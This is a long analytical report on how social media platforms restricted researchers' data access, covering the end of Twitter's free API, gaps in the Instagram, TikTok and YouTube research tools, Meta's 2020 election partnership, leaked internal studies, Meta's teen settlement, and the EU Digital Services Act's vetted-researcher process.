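Twitter announced the end of free access to its API in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. Fortune (2023) reports that the company needed revenue and that Musk claimed scammers had abused the API. The cheapest paid plan for reading posts cost $100 a month for 10,000 tweets, when 200 times as many had been free. A million tweets cost $5,000 a month, and *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) reports that the enterprise service cost $42,000 a month.

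Twitter's new free plan doesn't fit Musk's argument about scammers. It let a program publish 1,500 tweets a month but not search other people's tweets. Scammers mainly need to post, which they could still do for free up to that limit, while researchers, who mainly need to read, lost the free search they had used.

*Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review of the field, reports that Twitter threatened to sue researchers who did not delete the datasets they already had. In July 2023 the company, by then called X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had documented hate speech on the site. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024.

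Reddit restricted its free API in 2023. Mimizuka and colleagues suggest a commercial motive, unrelated to privacy or abuse. Developers of language models will pay for large collections of human writing, which gives a company that sells its users' posts a reason not to give them away.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Privacy was a poor reason to close it, because it covered only public posts, mostly from large pages and groups. But CrowdTangle had embarrassed the company when a *New York Times* reporter used it to publish daily lists of the Facebook links with the most engagement, which conservative commentators often dominated. Meta objected, with some justification, that engagement does not measure how many people see a post.

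The Meta Content Library, which replaced CrowdTangle, includes view counts, which CrowdTangle lacked. But Meta limits access mainly to academics and non-profit researchers, so most commercial newsrooms lost a tool they had used for years.

### How much research disappeared?

Murtfeldt and colleagues searched eight databases and found 33,306 studies that used Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The number of studies had grown by a median of 25% a year, but it fell by 13% after Twitter began charging for data access.

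The 13% fall in the number of studies was from 2023 to 2024, according to a summary of *RIP Twitter API* on Giglietto's website. In 2023, the year access closed, the number rose by 0.6%. If the 2022 total is set at 100, the total was about 101 in 2023 and 88 in 2024. If growth had continued at 25% a year, the 2024 total would have been 156, so the actual total was 44% below the trend.

That larger figure probably exaggerates the loss, because the median includes early years when a few extra papers produced a high growth rate. Assuming growth of 10% a year, the shortfall would be 28%. Some of the fall might have happened even if access had stayed free, since interest in pandemic tweets was fading and some users were leaving the site. In a narrower field, *The Rise and Fall of Twitter Data in Urban Analytics* (Smith, Gould and Manley, 2025) describes a period of "hype" about Twitter data followed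 by a decline.

Publication delays have the opposite effect. A study can easily take a year or two to get from data collection to a journal, so papers that appeared in 2023 mostly used tweets collected before the closure. Murtfeldt and colleagues think much of the 2024 research did too, and expect a further decline. Researchers can keep publishing from old collections for years, but those papers describe Twitter as it was under its previous owners. The number of papers therefore falls more slowly than scrutiny of X.

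*The Closure of the Twitter Academic API* (Bruns, 2024) summarizes a conference talk about an earlier survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. About 60% of the projects that 168 research groups described had stalled, ended or moved to other platforms. The survey was aimed at people whom the changes had affected, so the figure does not represent all Twitter research.

Accounts of the survey differ on how the threat of lawsuits affected researchers. According to Bruns's notes, over half cancelled projects because they feared X would sue them. In CJR's *Q&A* (2023), Josephine Lukito, one of the researchers behind the survey, says only that about half were concerned about legal action. Lukito's version is more likely to be right. Even if a team doesn't cancel its project, fear of a lawsuit might lead it to choose a less critical question.

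Some of the projects that stopped had helped defend the site against abuse. Botometer, a tool from Indiana University, estimated whether a Twitter account was a bot, and Musk had cited it when he argued about how many bots Twitter had. It stopped working properly without the API. The researchers who audited whether Twitter enforced its advertising policy identified advertisements through an API label that showed which application had posted a tweet. They lost the label and their free access while they were still collecting data.

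The closure had the mildly good effect of moving many researchers from Twitter to TikTok, Reddit and YouTube. They had studied Twitter more than the share of the public using it justified, because its data was easy to get. Bruns found the diversification "not entirely unwelcome", but noted that people were still choosing platforms by where they could get data.

### What the replacement tools leave out

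The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires large platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data, and most of these platforms offer research tools. Mimizuka and colleagues ran a survey that drew 180 responses, and most respondents who had applied for access had been rejected or had received no answer. Researchers who do get access can't easily tell what data is missing, because the platform decides what the tool returns.

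In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how many of the posts that Instagram and TikTok recommend can be found with the platforms' official research tools. They set up accounts for invented users interested in politics, running one on Instagram from July 2024 until the day after the US election and another on TikTok before the German election of February 2025. They recorded every post recommended to these accounts, more than 4,000 in total. With the research tools, they found about half of the Instagram posts and three-quarters of the TikTok ones.

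Most of the Instagram gap came from a rule that excluded small accounts. Meta has since relaxed the rule twice, and the table shows how much of the same feed each version would have hidden.

| Smallest account included | In force | Posts out of researchers' reach |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 followers | Until November 2024 | 49.35% |
| 1,000 followers | From 11 November 2024 | 11.45% |
| 100 followers | From 10 November 2025 | 2.47% |

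These percentages come from a single test account, so those for other users could be quite different. But the improvement is large, and it shows that Meta could have included most of these posts earlier. The first change came six days after the US election.

Meta has not closed the other gaps in the same way. For one Instagram post, the platform sent 236 pieces of information to the user's browser, but the research API returned only 100 of them. The missing fields included labels that seem, from their names, to record fact-checks, warnings and limits on a post's reach. An auditor needs these labels to tell whether Meta suppressed a post. Neither company's tool covers Instagram Stories or live video.

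Posts also disappear. On 4 March 2025, only 54% of the political posts from the TikTok feed were still online, compared with 79% of the others. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything that is no longer available. The privacy argument for this rule is strong because it protects people who regret what they posted. But it also makes researchers delete posts that TikTok took down for breaking its rules, so they can't study how far those posts spread. At each check, at least 7% of the missing posts had already passed a million views.

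YouTube never closed its API, but its search function has a similar effect. For *Forgetful by Design?* (2025), Rieder, Padilla and Coromina ran 11 searches every week for six months. For popular subjects, a search returned around 450 videos for each of the most recent 20 days, about 130 a day for the 40 days before that, and 20 or fewer a day for anything older, even though the older videos were still on YouTube.

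The table shows what a researcher would have found about the June 2024 European Parliament elections by searching on different dates for videos from the same month.

| Date of search | Videos found | Videos that matched the subject |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | 8,354 | 2,105 |
| 15 July | 3,035 | 1,246 |
| 19 August | 635 | 500 |
| 28 October | 610 | 485 |

Of the ten most-viewed videos in the first search, nine still appeared in July, but only five did from August onwards. A researcher who started in August could conclude that YouTube had little coverage of the campaign. Rieder and colleagues think the search function favours recent videos because YouTube designed it for viewers, and they do not accuse YouTube of hiding anything. This means a company can hamper scrutiny without deciding to withhold data.

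In 2023, YouTube removed a feature that listed videos related to a given video. The list had shown outsiders part of how the recommendation system connected one video to the next.

### Access by permission

The most ambitious alternative to open data was a partnership between Meta and outside academics to study the 2020 US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company and had the final say over what they published.

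In an experiment from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a team led by Andrew Guess of Princeton University replaced the usual feeds of a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with posts in reverse chronological order. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). Their political knowledge, polarization and other main attitudes did not change significantly.

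Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the findings added to evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarization. The journal *Science*, which had published three of the first four papers, objected to that reading. Removing the algorithm for three months can't reveal the effects of years of earlier use. The later experiment on X's feed suggests one reason, which is that people kept following the accounts the algorithm had introduced to them.

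The experiment also had a problem that the paper did not mention. Around election day, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's normal feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess's team was therefore comparing the chronological feed with an altered version of the normal one for about seven of the 13 weeks. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% during this period.

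Guess and colleagues reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed by 24% throughout the experiment, the usual algorithm's feed would have contained only about 22% less than the chronological one (1 − 0.591 ÷ 0.76). The correction is probably smaller because the changes covered only part of the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues' finding has much less effect on the polarization result than on the claim that Facebook's algorithm filters out misinformation.

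The original authors replied that their conclusions stood. They had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the project, agreed that Facebook had announced the measures publicly, but said the researchers had not discussed them much. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* quotes Wagner as saying that this "doesn't do Facebook any favors" with people who suspect it of hiding things.

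Meta had an obvious reason to make the changes after a disputed election, and nothing suggests that it made them to influence the study. But it knew the research plan and controlled the feed, and outsiders still don't know when most of the 63 changes began or what each one did. Bagchi and colleagues could measure their combined effect only because Meta had given researchers a dataset of links and views, originally for Social Science One. Meta has not updated that dataset since 2022, so nobody could use it to check an experiment on a later election.

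Wagner watched the project for three years, including more than 350 online meetings. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he said the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, and that the academics could not have done them any other way. But he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not want other companies to copy it.

The academics never had the raw data on their own computers. They checked code and watched Meta's staff run it. Some wanted to test new designs for the feed, but Meta limited them to changes it could already make. Meta also refused one team's request for data on who followed whom. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team on the project was using such data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

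Meta's staff also recommended finishing the experiments first, after telling Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. This made practical sense because the experiments were easier to analyse than the other studies. It also meant that the first headlines were mostly favourable to Meta.

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". They were independent in their analysis and wording, but Meta decided which questions they could investigate.

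The project is still producing results, including a July 2026 paper that covers 231 million adult American Facebook accounts, more than any browser extension could reach. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, an Australian misinformation researcher, explains in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that sources repeatedly caught posting falsehoods supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw. About 23% of users received nearly 80% of all content from these sources. In an experiment with nearly 16,000 volunteers, Meta removed most of these sources' posts from half the volunteers' feeds for three months around the election. None of the ten outcomes the team measured changed, including belief in false claims.

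Rizoiu calls the study good science but points out that it removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, and that the emergency changes had already cleaned up everyone's feed. The analysis could also count only sources that Meta's fact-checkers had caught. Meta stopped using outside fact-checkers in the United States in April 2025, three months after announcing the decision and more than a year before this evidence appeared. The authors say exposure to falsehoods could now rise considerably and that nobody could repeat their experiment there.

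Meta has not set up a comparable project since. Tucker, who co-led this one, now recommends experiments that don't need a platform's cooperation. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (Tucker and Allen, 2025) responds to the study that used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds.

### Did closing the data reduce manipulation?

If open data mainly helped abusers, manipulation should have become rarer or less effective after platforms closed it. The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, tracks covert campaigns by foreign states, and EEAS (2026) describes 540 incidents in 2025, involving about 43,000 pieces of content. X carried 88% of them, Telegram 3% and Facebook 2%, according to Polskie Radio (2026).

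The EEAS attributes the concentration of manipulation it found on X partly to networks of fake accounts, which are easy to create there, and partly to easier access to data. Most other large platforms restrict the data that would show how much manipulation they have. The EEAS also warns that its sample does not represent all such activity, so the concentration does not establish that X has a far worse problem than its competitors.

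To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that two platforms each carry 10,000 manipulative posts, and that investigators can examine 70% of the posts on one and 5% on the other. They would find 7,000 manipulative posts on the first and 500 on the second. The more open platform would appear to have 93% of the manipulative posts, although both have the same number. A company that cares only about its reputation would therefore have a reason to close its data.

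The EEAS finds X relatively open even after the price rises of 2023. A government agency can pay for data that a doctoral student can't afford, and other platforms may not sell theirs at any price. Governments that run manipulation campaigns can also pay. Russia has budgeted about €1.56 billion for state-controlled media in 2026, according to the EEAS, and a year of X's enterprise access at the 2023 price would cost about 0.03% of that. High prices therefore exclude academics more often than intelligence services.

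None of these studies and reports shows that manipulation fell after a platform closed its data. The EEAS counted 147 incidents involving AI in 2025, up from 41 the year before, but its figures can't show whether there would have been more with open APIs. The best argument for closure is still that it can prevent the misuse of personal data. When Facebook stopped apps from reading friends' profiles, it removed the method Kogan had used and probably prevented other apps from using it, though nobody has counted how many.

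Testing Musk's claim about scammers would require counting automated accounts before and after February 2023. Outsiders could use Botometer for this until Twitter's new prices cut off its data.

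## What did companies' unpublished research contain?

Platforms' own staff kept studying their data while outsiders were losing access to it. Leaks and lawsuits have since made some of that work public, so we can check whether companies were hiding evidence of harm or know-how that abusers could have used. Some researchers trace the companies' reluctance to publish to 2014, when Facebook published an experiment and came to regret it.

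### The experiment that Facebook published

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 randomly chosen people who used the site in English, without telling them. For one group, it hid some of their friends' posts that contained a positive word, and for another, some that contained a negative word. Each time a feed loaded, each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in what everyone in the experiment wrote.

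When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. Hiding negative posts had an opposite and similarly small effect. Those who posted wrote roughly 200 words each that week, so the largest effect was about one fewer positive word for every five people. Counting words is also a crude way to measure mood, since the software would count the "happy" in "not happy" as a positive word.

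Facebook's Adam Kramer and two co-authors from Cornell published the results in June 2014 as evidence of "massive-scale emotional contagion". Pew Research Center suggested that many people would find such tiny shifts "meh", but the experiment's secrecy caused an outcry. The journal's editor, Verma, worried in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook might not have properly obtained consent or let people opt out. Facebook had treated users' acceptance of its data policy as consent. As a private company, it did not have to follow the US rules on research with human subjects, and Cornell had decided that its review process didn't apply because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes.

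Facebook ran the test partly to find out whether emotional posts were more engaging. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words. This was the most useful result for designing a feed, but it got much less attention.

### Did the outcry stop companies from publishing?

A few weeks later the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and several colleagues warned in *Nature* that this kind of condemnation would lead companies to run experiments in secret. Companies test changes to their feeds all the time, and the public had objected only to a test it could read about. Kramer's apology fits this argument, because he wrote that the benefits of the paper might not have justified the anxiety it caused.

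Companies kept experimenting but published little about the effects of their algorithms. In 2023, Narayanan could find only two such studies by major platforms. But companies didn't stop publishing altogether. In 2015, Facebook's researchers described in *Science* how the feed affected the political news that 10 million users saw. In 2022, LinkedIn staff and outside academics published experiments on more than 20 million LinkedIn users, who didn't know they were taking part. For its 2020 election studies, Meta asked participants for consent and brought in outside academics, so the outcry may have improved some research.

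Platforms had published few studies of this kind before 2014 either, and nobody outside the companies knows how many they ran. The outcry probably made companies more careful about what they published, but it is hard to show that they published less, as Meyer feared they would.

### The Facebook Files

In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing the Facebook Files, a series based on internal documents that Frances Haugen had copied. Several concerned Facebook's ranking change of January 2018, which favoured what it called "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and reshares among friends. Facebook said the change would improve people's well-being. Its staff had also worried that users were commenting and posting less.

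Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, soon complained to Facebook that the new feed rewarded his site's most divisive articles. Political parties in Europe told Facebook's researchers that they had started attacking their opponents more because attacks now spread further. One Polish party estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. None of these people had the formula, but they could see which posts did well and made more of them, so keeping the weights secret did not prevent this kind of gaming.

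Facebook's data scientists knew that reshared posts carried more misinformation, and they proposed removing the extra points that the ranking formula gave to posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. Facebook made this change for posts about health and civic topics in spring 2020. According to an executive's memo, Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend it to other topics if it would noticeably reduce the interactions that the formula was meant to increase.

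Another proposal was to give less weight to the angry-face reaction, which had counted for five times as much as a like since 2017. Facebook cut the weight to four in 2018, to 1.5 in early 2020 and to zero that September. *The Washington Post* reported from the same documents that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence but were just as active. The last cut seems to have done Facebook no harm, yet it came three years after the company introduced the weight. An auditor who had known the weight could have called for Facebook to test that cut much earlier.

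Nick Clegg, then a Facebook vice-president, replied that the *Journal*'s articles contained "deliberate mischaracterizations", and the company complained that reporters had chosen documents selectively. Zuckerberg called it illogical to think that Facebook promoted anger for profit, saying that advertisers don't want their ads next to angry content. The complaint about selection has some merit, because many of the memos came from employees who were arguing for a change, and the leak shows their side more fully than the reasons for rejecting it. But the weights and the dates on which Facebook changed them don't depend on anyone's interpretation.

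One of the best-known findings, from a 2019 Facebook slide, was that Instagram, which the company owns, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that on 11 of the survey's 12 subjects, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. If Facebook had published the whole survey in 2019, readers would have had both results from the start, not just the quoted figure.

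Researchers at Harvard later built a searchable archive of the documents. The Shorenstein Center describes 19 internal studies of harm to young people and matches their findings to gaps in public knowledge that the US Surgeon General listed in 2023. Facebook therefore already had evidence on some of the questions health officials were asking.

Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* argues that internal documents are far more compelling than the studies Meta sponsored with academics. The documents are better evidence of what executives knew and decided, but a randomized experiment is usually more reliable than a memo for measuring the size of an effect on users. Some of the leaked documents describe randomized experiments too.

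### Project Mercury

School districts across the United States sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat over harm to students. Their lawyers got internal documents through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant records. A filing made public in November 2025 described Project Mercury, a 2020 study by Meta and the survey company Nielsen of what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and said they judged themselves against other people less.

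The plaintiffs say Meta then called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One researcher insisted the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco industry's silence about cigarettes. The plaintiffs also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

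Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company ended the study because its methodology was flawed. On social media, he said it had failed to overcome expectation effects, meaning that people who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better after quitting because they expect to. This is a real difficulty because participants know whether they have quit Facebook, and researchers can't give them a placebo as they could in a drug trial. The remark about the media narrative may have been a clumsy way of making the same point.

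Meta could have tried a better design, though. Researchers can ask people beforehand what they expect and check whether only the pessimists improve. They can also change the feed without telling participants how, which avoids the problem but needs more careful consent than Facebook sought in 2012.

Published studies of quitting have the same weakness and found effects in the same direction. By early 2020, a team led by the economist Hunt Allcott had published an experiment in which people left Facebook for four weeks and reported slightly better well-being. In a larger experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) found that leaving Facebook for six weeks improved emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. Reason (2025) took this as little evidence of harm. Eight of the 27 authors worked for Meta, as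 Reason noted, so the company did eventually help publish a result much like Mercury's.

Project Mercury therefore added little to what scientists knew about quitting Facebook. It mattered mainly as evidence of what Meta knew when it spoke to Congress, but that evidence is incomplete. When the story was first reported, the public could read the plaintiffs' quotations but not the documents behind them, which Meta had asked the court to strike. Congress also couldn't have inferred much about teenage girls on Instagram from an average effect on Facebook users.

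### From the documents to the settlement

Dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023. The Washington State Attorney General said internal documents proved that Meta knew its features carried risks and publicly downplayed them. Meta responded that the complaint used "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents", according to JURIST's *unredacted lawsuit alleges Meta purposely designed social media platforms to attract children* (2023).

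The first federal trial of the states' claims began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, Meta settled with more than 50 attorneys general for up to about $17 billion while denying the allegations, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that the judge approved the agreement the same day, giving Meta six months to change its products.

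The main changes for users under 18 appear in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026):

| Feature | What Meta agreed to |
|---|---|
| Daily use | A two-hour limit that only a parent can lift |
| Night-time use | A block from midnight to 6 a.m. that only a parent can lift |
| Notifications | None by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours |
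| Likes and filters | No like counts and no cosmetic surgery filters |
| Ranking | The option of a feed that is not personalized |
| Reports of harmful content | A response to 90% of them within six hours |
| Oversight | An independent auditor who can take concerns to the attorneys general |

If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night-time block will grow to nine hours. Meta (2026) argues that the measures will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. This argument serves Meta's interests, but a teenager who has used up two hours on Instagram can still open TikTok.

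TikTok found in internal research that a time-limit tool teenagers could override cut their average daily use only from 108.5 minutes to 107. Reporters read the findings in 2024 in a badly redacted court filing from Kentucky. The result suggests to anyone negotiating a limit that a parental lock matters more than the number of hours.

The settlement changes ranking least. Teenagers can choose a feed that isn't personalized, but Meta can keep optimizing the personalized one for engagement. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that the agreement leaves Meta's business model unchanged. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it still has a reason to hold young people's attention.

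The states would probably have pursued Meta in some way without Haugen, since 44 attorneys general had already urged Facebook in May 2021 to drop its plan for a children's version of Instagram. But her leak gave them a much better idea of which records to demand. They announced their investigation two months after the first Facebook Files. The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General Jay Jones Announces a $17 Billion Landmark Settlement with Meta* dates the investigation to 2021 and says it found that Meta had internally documented harm to children's mental health.

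Internal documents were close to essential for the claim that Meta misled the public, because the states had to show what the company knew. The claim that it illegally collected data on children under 13 depended much less on research into harm. James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media credited the settlement to "devastating evidence" at the trial and to bills pending in California. Meta also faced other lawsuits. In May it had joined Google, TikTok and Snap in settling the first federal school-district case due for trial, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), but hundreds of other districts' cases were still pending.

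The documents probably made the settlement larger and earlier, but nobody can say by how much. It is also too soon to know whether the new limits help teenagers. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to check this independently now that researchers have lost so much of their data access.

### What could an abuser have used?

*Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) lists many allegations from the school districts' court filing besides those about Project Mercury. The filing alleges that Meta optimized for teenagers' engagement despite knowing that this showed them more harmful content, and that it removed accounts for attempted sex trafficking only after catching them 17 times. Stone disputed the allegations and said that Meta now removes such accounts as soon as someone flags them.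 That same month, Reuters reported that, according to other internal documents, Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud.

The table sorts the main revelations by who could have used them.

| Revelation | Use to an abuser | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Reshares carried more misinformation | Little, since publishers and parties had noticed what spread | High: it identifies a weight to test |
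| An angry face counted as five likes | Some, until Facebook changed it | High |
| Zuckerberg's reluctance to extend a fix | None | High: it shows who decided, and why |
| Instagram's body image survey | Very little | High: it suggests whom to study |
| Project Mercury | None | Moderate: similar studies were public |
| TikTok's estimate that 260 videos can form a habit | Some, to a rival designing an app | High |
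| 17 strikes for attempted trafficking | High | High |
| 95% certainty before banning a fraudulent advertiser | High | High |

Most of the research was evidence of harm, and an abuser could apply little of it. None of these revelations would let anyone rebuild Facebook's ranking system. The most dangerous items are enforcement rules, which resemble the spam cut-offs that X still withholds. A trafficker who knew about the 17 strikes could have taken more risks. But such rules are also the ones that public anger is most likely to change, and once the company changes a rule, the old number is useless to criminals.

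This sorting has a serious weakness, because whistleblowers and plaintiffs look for damaging papers. Suppose a company has done 1,000 studies, of which 50 found harm. If a whistleblower leaks 40 of those and 10 others, 80% of the leaked studies will show harm, compared with 5% of all the company's research. The leaks therefore establish that particular findings existed, but not what share of withheld research found harm.

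Documents made public through leaks and lawsuits may make withheld research look safer than it is. A lawyer suing over teenagers' mental health has no reason to seek out a technical guide to evading spam filters. The news site Gizmodo had academics help it review the documents Haugen leaked before publishing them, partly to avoid helping people who might abuse Facebook. If the companies' files contain dangerous methods, responsible people would be least likely to release those papers.

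### Does exposure discourage companies from looking?

In October 2021, Zuckerberg also objected that if the public attacks companies that study their own effects, companies will learn that it is safer not to do such research at all. He thought other companies had already drawn that conclusion.

Companies have an incentive not to study harm, since a company that finds harm and does nothing looks worse in court than one that never checked. The school districts' allegations against TikTok, Google and Snapchat were generally less detailed than those against Meta, perhaps because Meta had done more research or because its rivals had written less down. All four companies settled the first case, so even if the other three had fewer embarrassing studies, that did not spare them a settlement.

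Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, told the US Senate in September 2025 that the company had restricted research on children's safety in virtual reality after Haugen's leak, and that its lawyers had screened and sometimes vetoed studies. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. Both accounts could be true, because a company can approve many studies while its lawyers steer researchers away from the questions most likely to produce damaging answers.

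Zuckerberg's explanation doesn't account for Project Mercury, because Meta ended it in 2020, before the leak. OpenAI likewise stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk without any comparable leak of its research. Companies have other reasons to avoid this research, including the cost of a good study and the chance that acting on its findings would reduce engagement.

The risk of discouraging research is still a good reason not to rely on leaks. Leaks do the most damage to companies that investigated a problem and kept quiet, and none to companies that never investigated. If Meta had published the Instagram survey in full or repeated Project Mercury with a better design, it would have faced some bad headlines, but the states could not have accused it of hiding those results.

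## Can the law open platforms to researchers without opening them to abusers?

Leaks usually come after the harm, and Meta's partnership with academics gave outsiders only as much access as Meta chose. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, takes part of that choice away from the companies. Article 40 gives researchers a right to data from the largest platforms, for certain purposes and under conditions meant to keep abusers out. This arrangement resembles what Shevlane called structured access, except that public authorities set many of the conditions.

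The duty applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission, the EU's executive, added Reddit, the game platform Roblox and ChatGPT to the list in August 2026. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine. Companies have four months to comply after the Commission designates them, so OpenAI's new duties start around December 2026.

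### Public and non-public data

Researchers can get data in two ways, which the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explains.

| | Public data (paragraph 12) | Non-public data (paragraph 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Posts and comments that anyone can see | What each user saw, results of A/B tests |
| Who can apply | Academics and non-profit researchers | Researchers at a research organisation |
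| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |
| Time allowed | No fixed limit, but no "undue delay" | 80 working days, which the regulator can extend |
| Free publication of results | Optional | Compulsory |

Researchers could use the non-public data to answer questions that they couldn't answer from X's published code. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure for paragraph 4, gives examples of what researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw, the data used to personalize their feeds, and logs of changes to moderation systems. *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14*, from a research institute in Berlin, adds internal documentation. The regulation doesn't mention ranking weights or trained models, but its list isn't exhaustive.

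Researchers can't ask precisely for data they don't know exists, so platforms must publish catalogues of what they hold. Most contain very little information. In *Open Sesame?*, Klinger, Ohme and Seiling (2026) give the catalogue of XNXX, a pornography site, as a good if incomplete example, and Meta's as a bad one.

### From application to data

Researchers apply for non-public data through an online portal. Most of the big platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, usually decides on the application. Researchers elsewhere in the EU can apply through their own national regulator, but that regulator only gives an opinion.

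Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven tests. Applicants must work for a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the project, promise to publish the results free of charge and show that they can keep the data secure. The project must need all the data they ask for, and it must study a "systemic risk" in the EU or a measure against one. Systemic risks include illegal content and harm to elections, children or fundamental rights.

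If the application passes, the regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request", which sets the conditions and the date for access. The platform can ask for changes only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would create serious risks to security or to confidential information such as trade secrets. Either way, it has to propose an alternative. Commercial considerations can change how researchers get the data, but they don't automatically justify a refusal. A platform that disagrees with the regulator's answer can request mediation at its own expense, although the regulator doesn't have to take part.

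| Step | Longest time allowed |
|---|---|
| Regulator decides on the application | 80 working days |
| Platform asks for changes | 15 days |
| Regulator answers | 15 days |
| Platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation | 40 working days |

Together these steps can take 145 working days and 30 calendar days, or nearly eight months. The regulator can extend the first step, and a court case could add much more time. The law firm Matheson explains on Mondaq that a platform can use Irish appeal procedures if it thinks a researcher is not entitled to any data.

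For sensitive data, the regulator can require researchers to work inside a secure environment run by the platform or a third party. The operator gives each researcher a separate login, records what they do and guards against copying. It must also supply enough computing power for the project. Someone like Kogan, who had a university post and passed Facebook data to Cambridge Analytica, could sign all the declarations but would find it much harder to take the data out.

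The platform can't add its own conditions to the regulator's. TikTok requires users of its research tool to delete their copies of posts that are no longer online, but it could impose that rule on vetted researchers only if the reasoned request included it. However, a platform that runs the secure environment could use its logs to see what the researchers are looking for.

### The first year without data

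Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to study how political livestreams and hidden advertising by influencers had promoted candidates on TikTok before Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate whose posts had drawn 120 million views, won the first round with 23% of the vote, and Romania's Constitutional Court then annulled the result. The team asked for public posts that TikTok's research tool didn't reliably return, and for non-public data such as user-reported posts and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines.

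The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven tests. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They worked full-time at universities but submitted their proof in a language the regulator did not accept. They also said too little about their independence, their security measures, why they needed the data and what they would publish. They had prepared the application much as they would a grant proposal, although it was a legal request that a platform could challenge in court.

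The regulator had not yet asked TikTok for anything when it issued this rejection, but Wired's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers* (2026) attributes the decision to TikTok.

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that a Commission official said in May that no researcher had yet obtained access. Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) summarizes a conference talk on 16 September in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said regulators still had not approved any applications.

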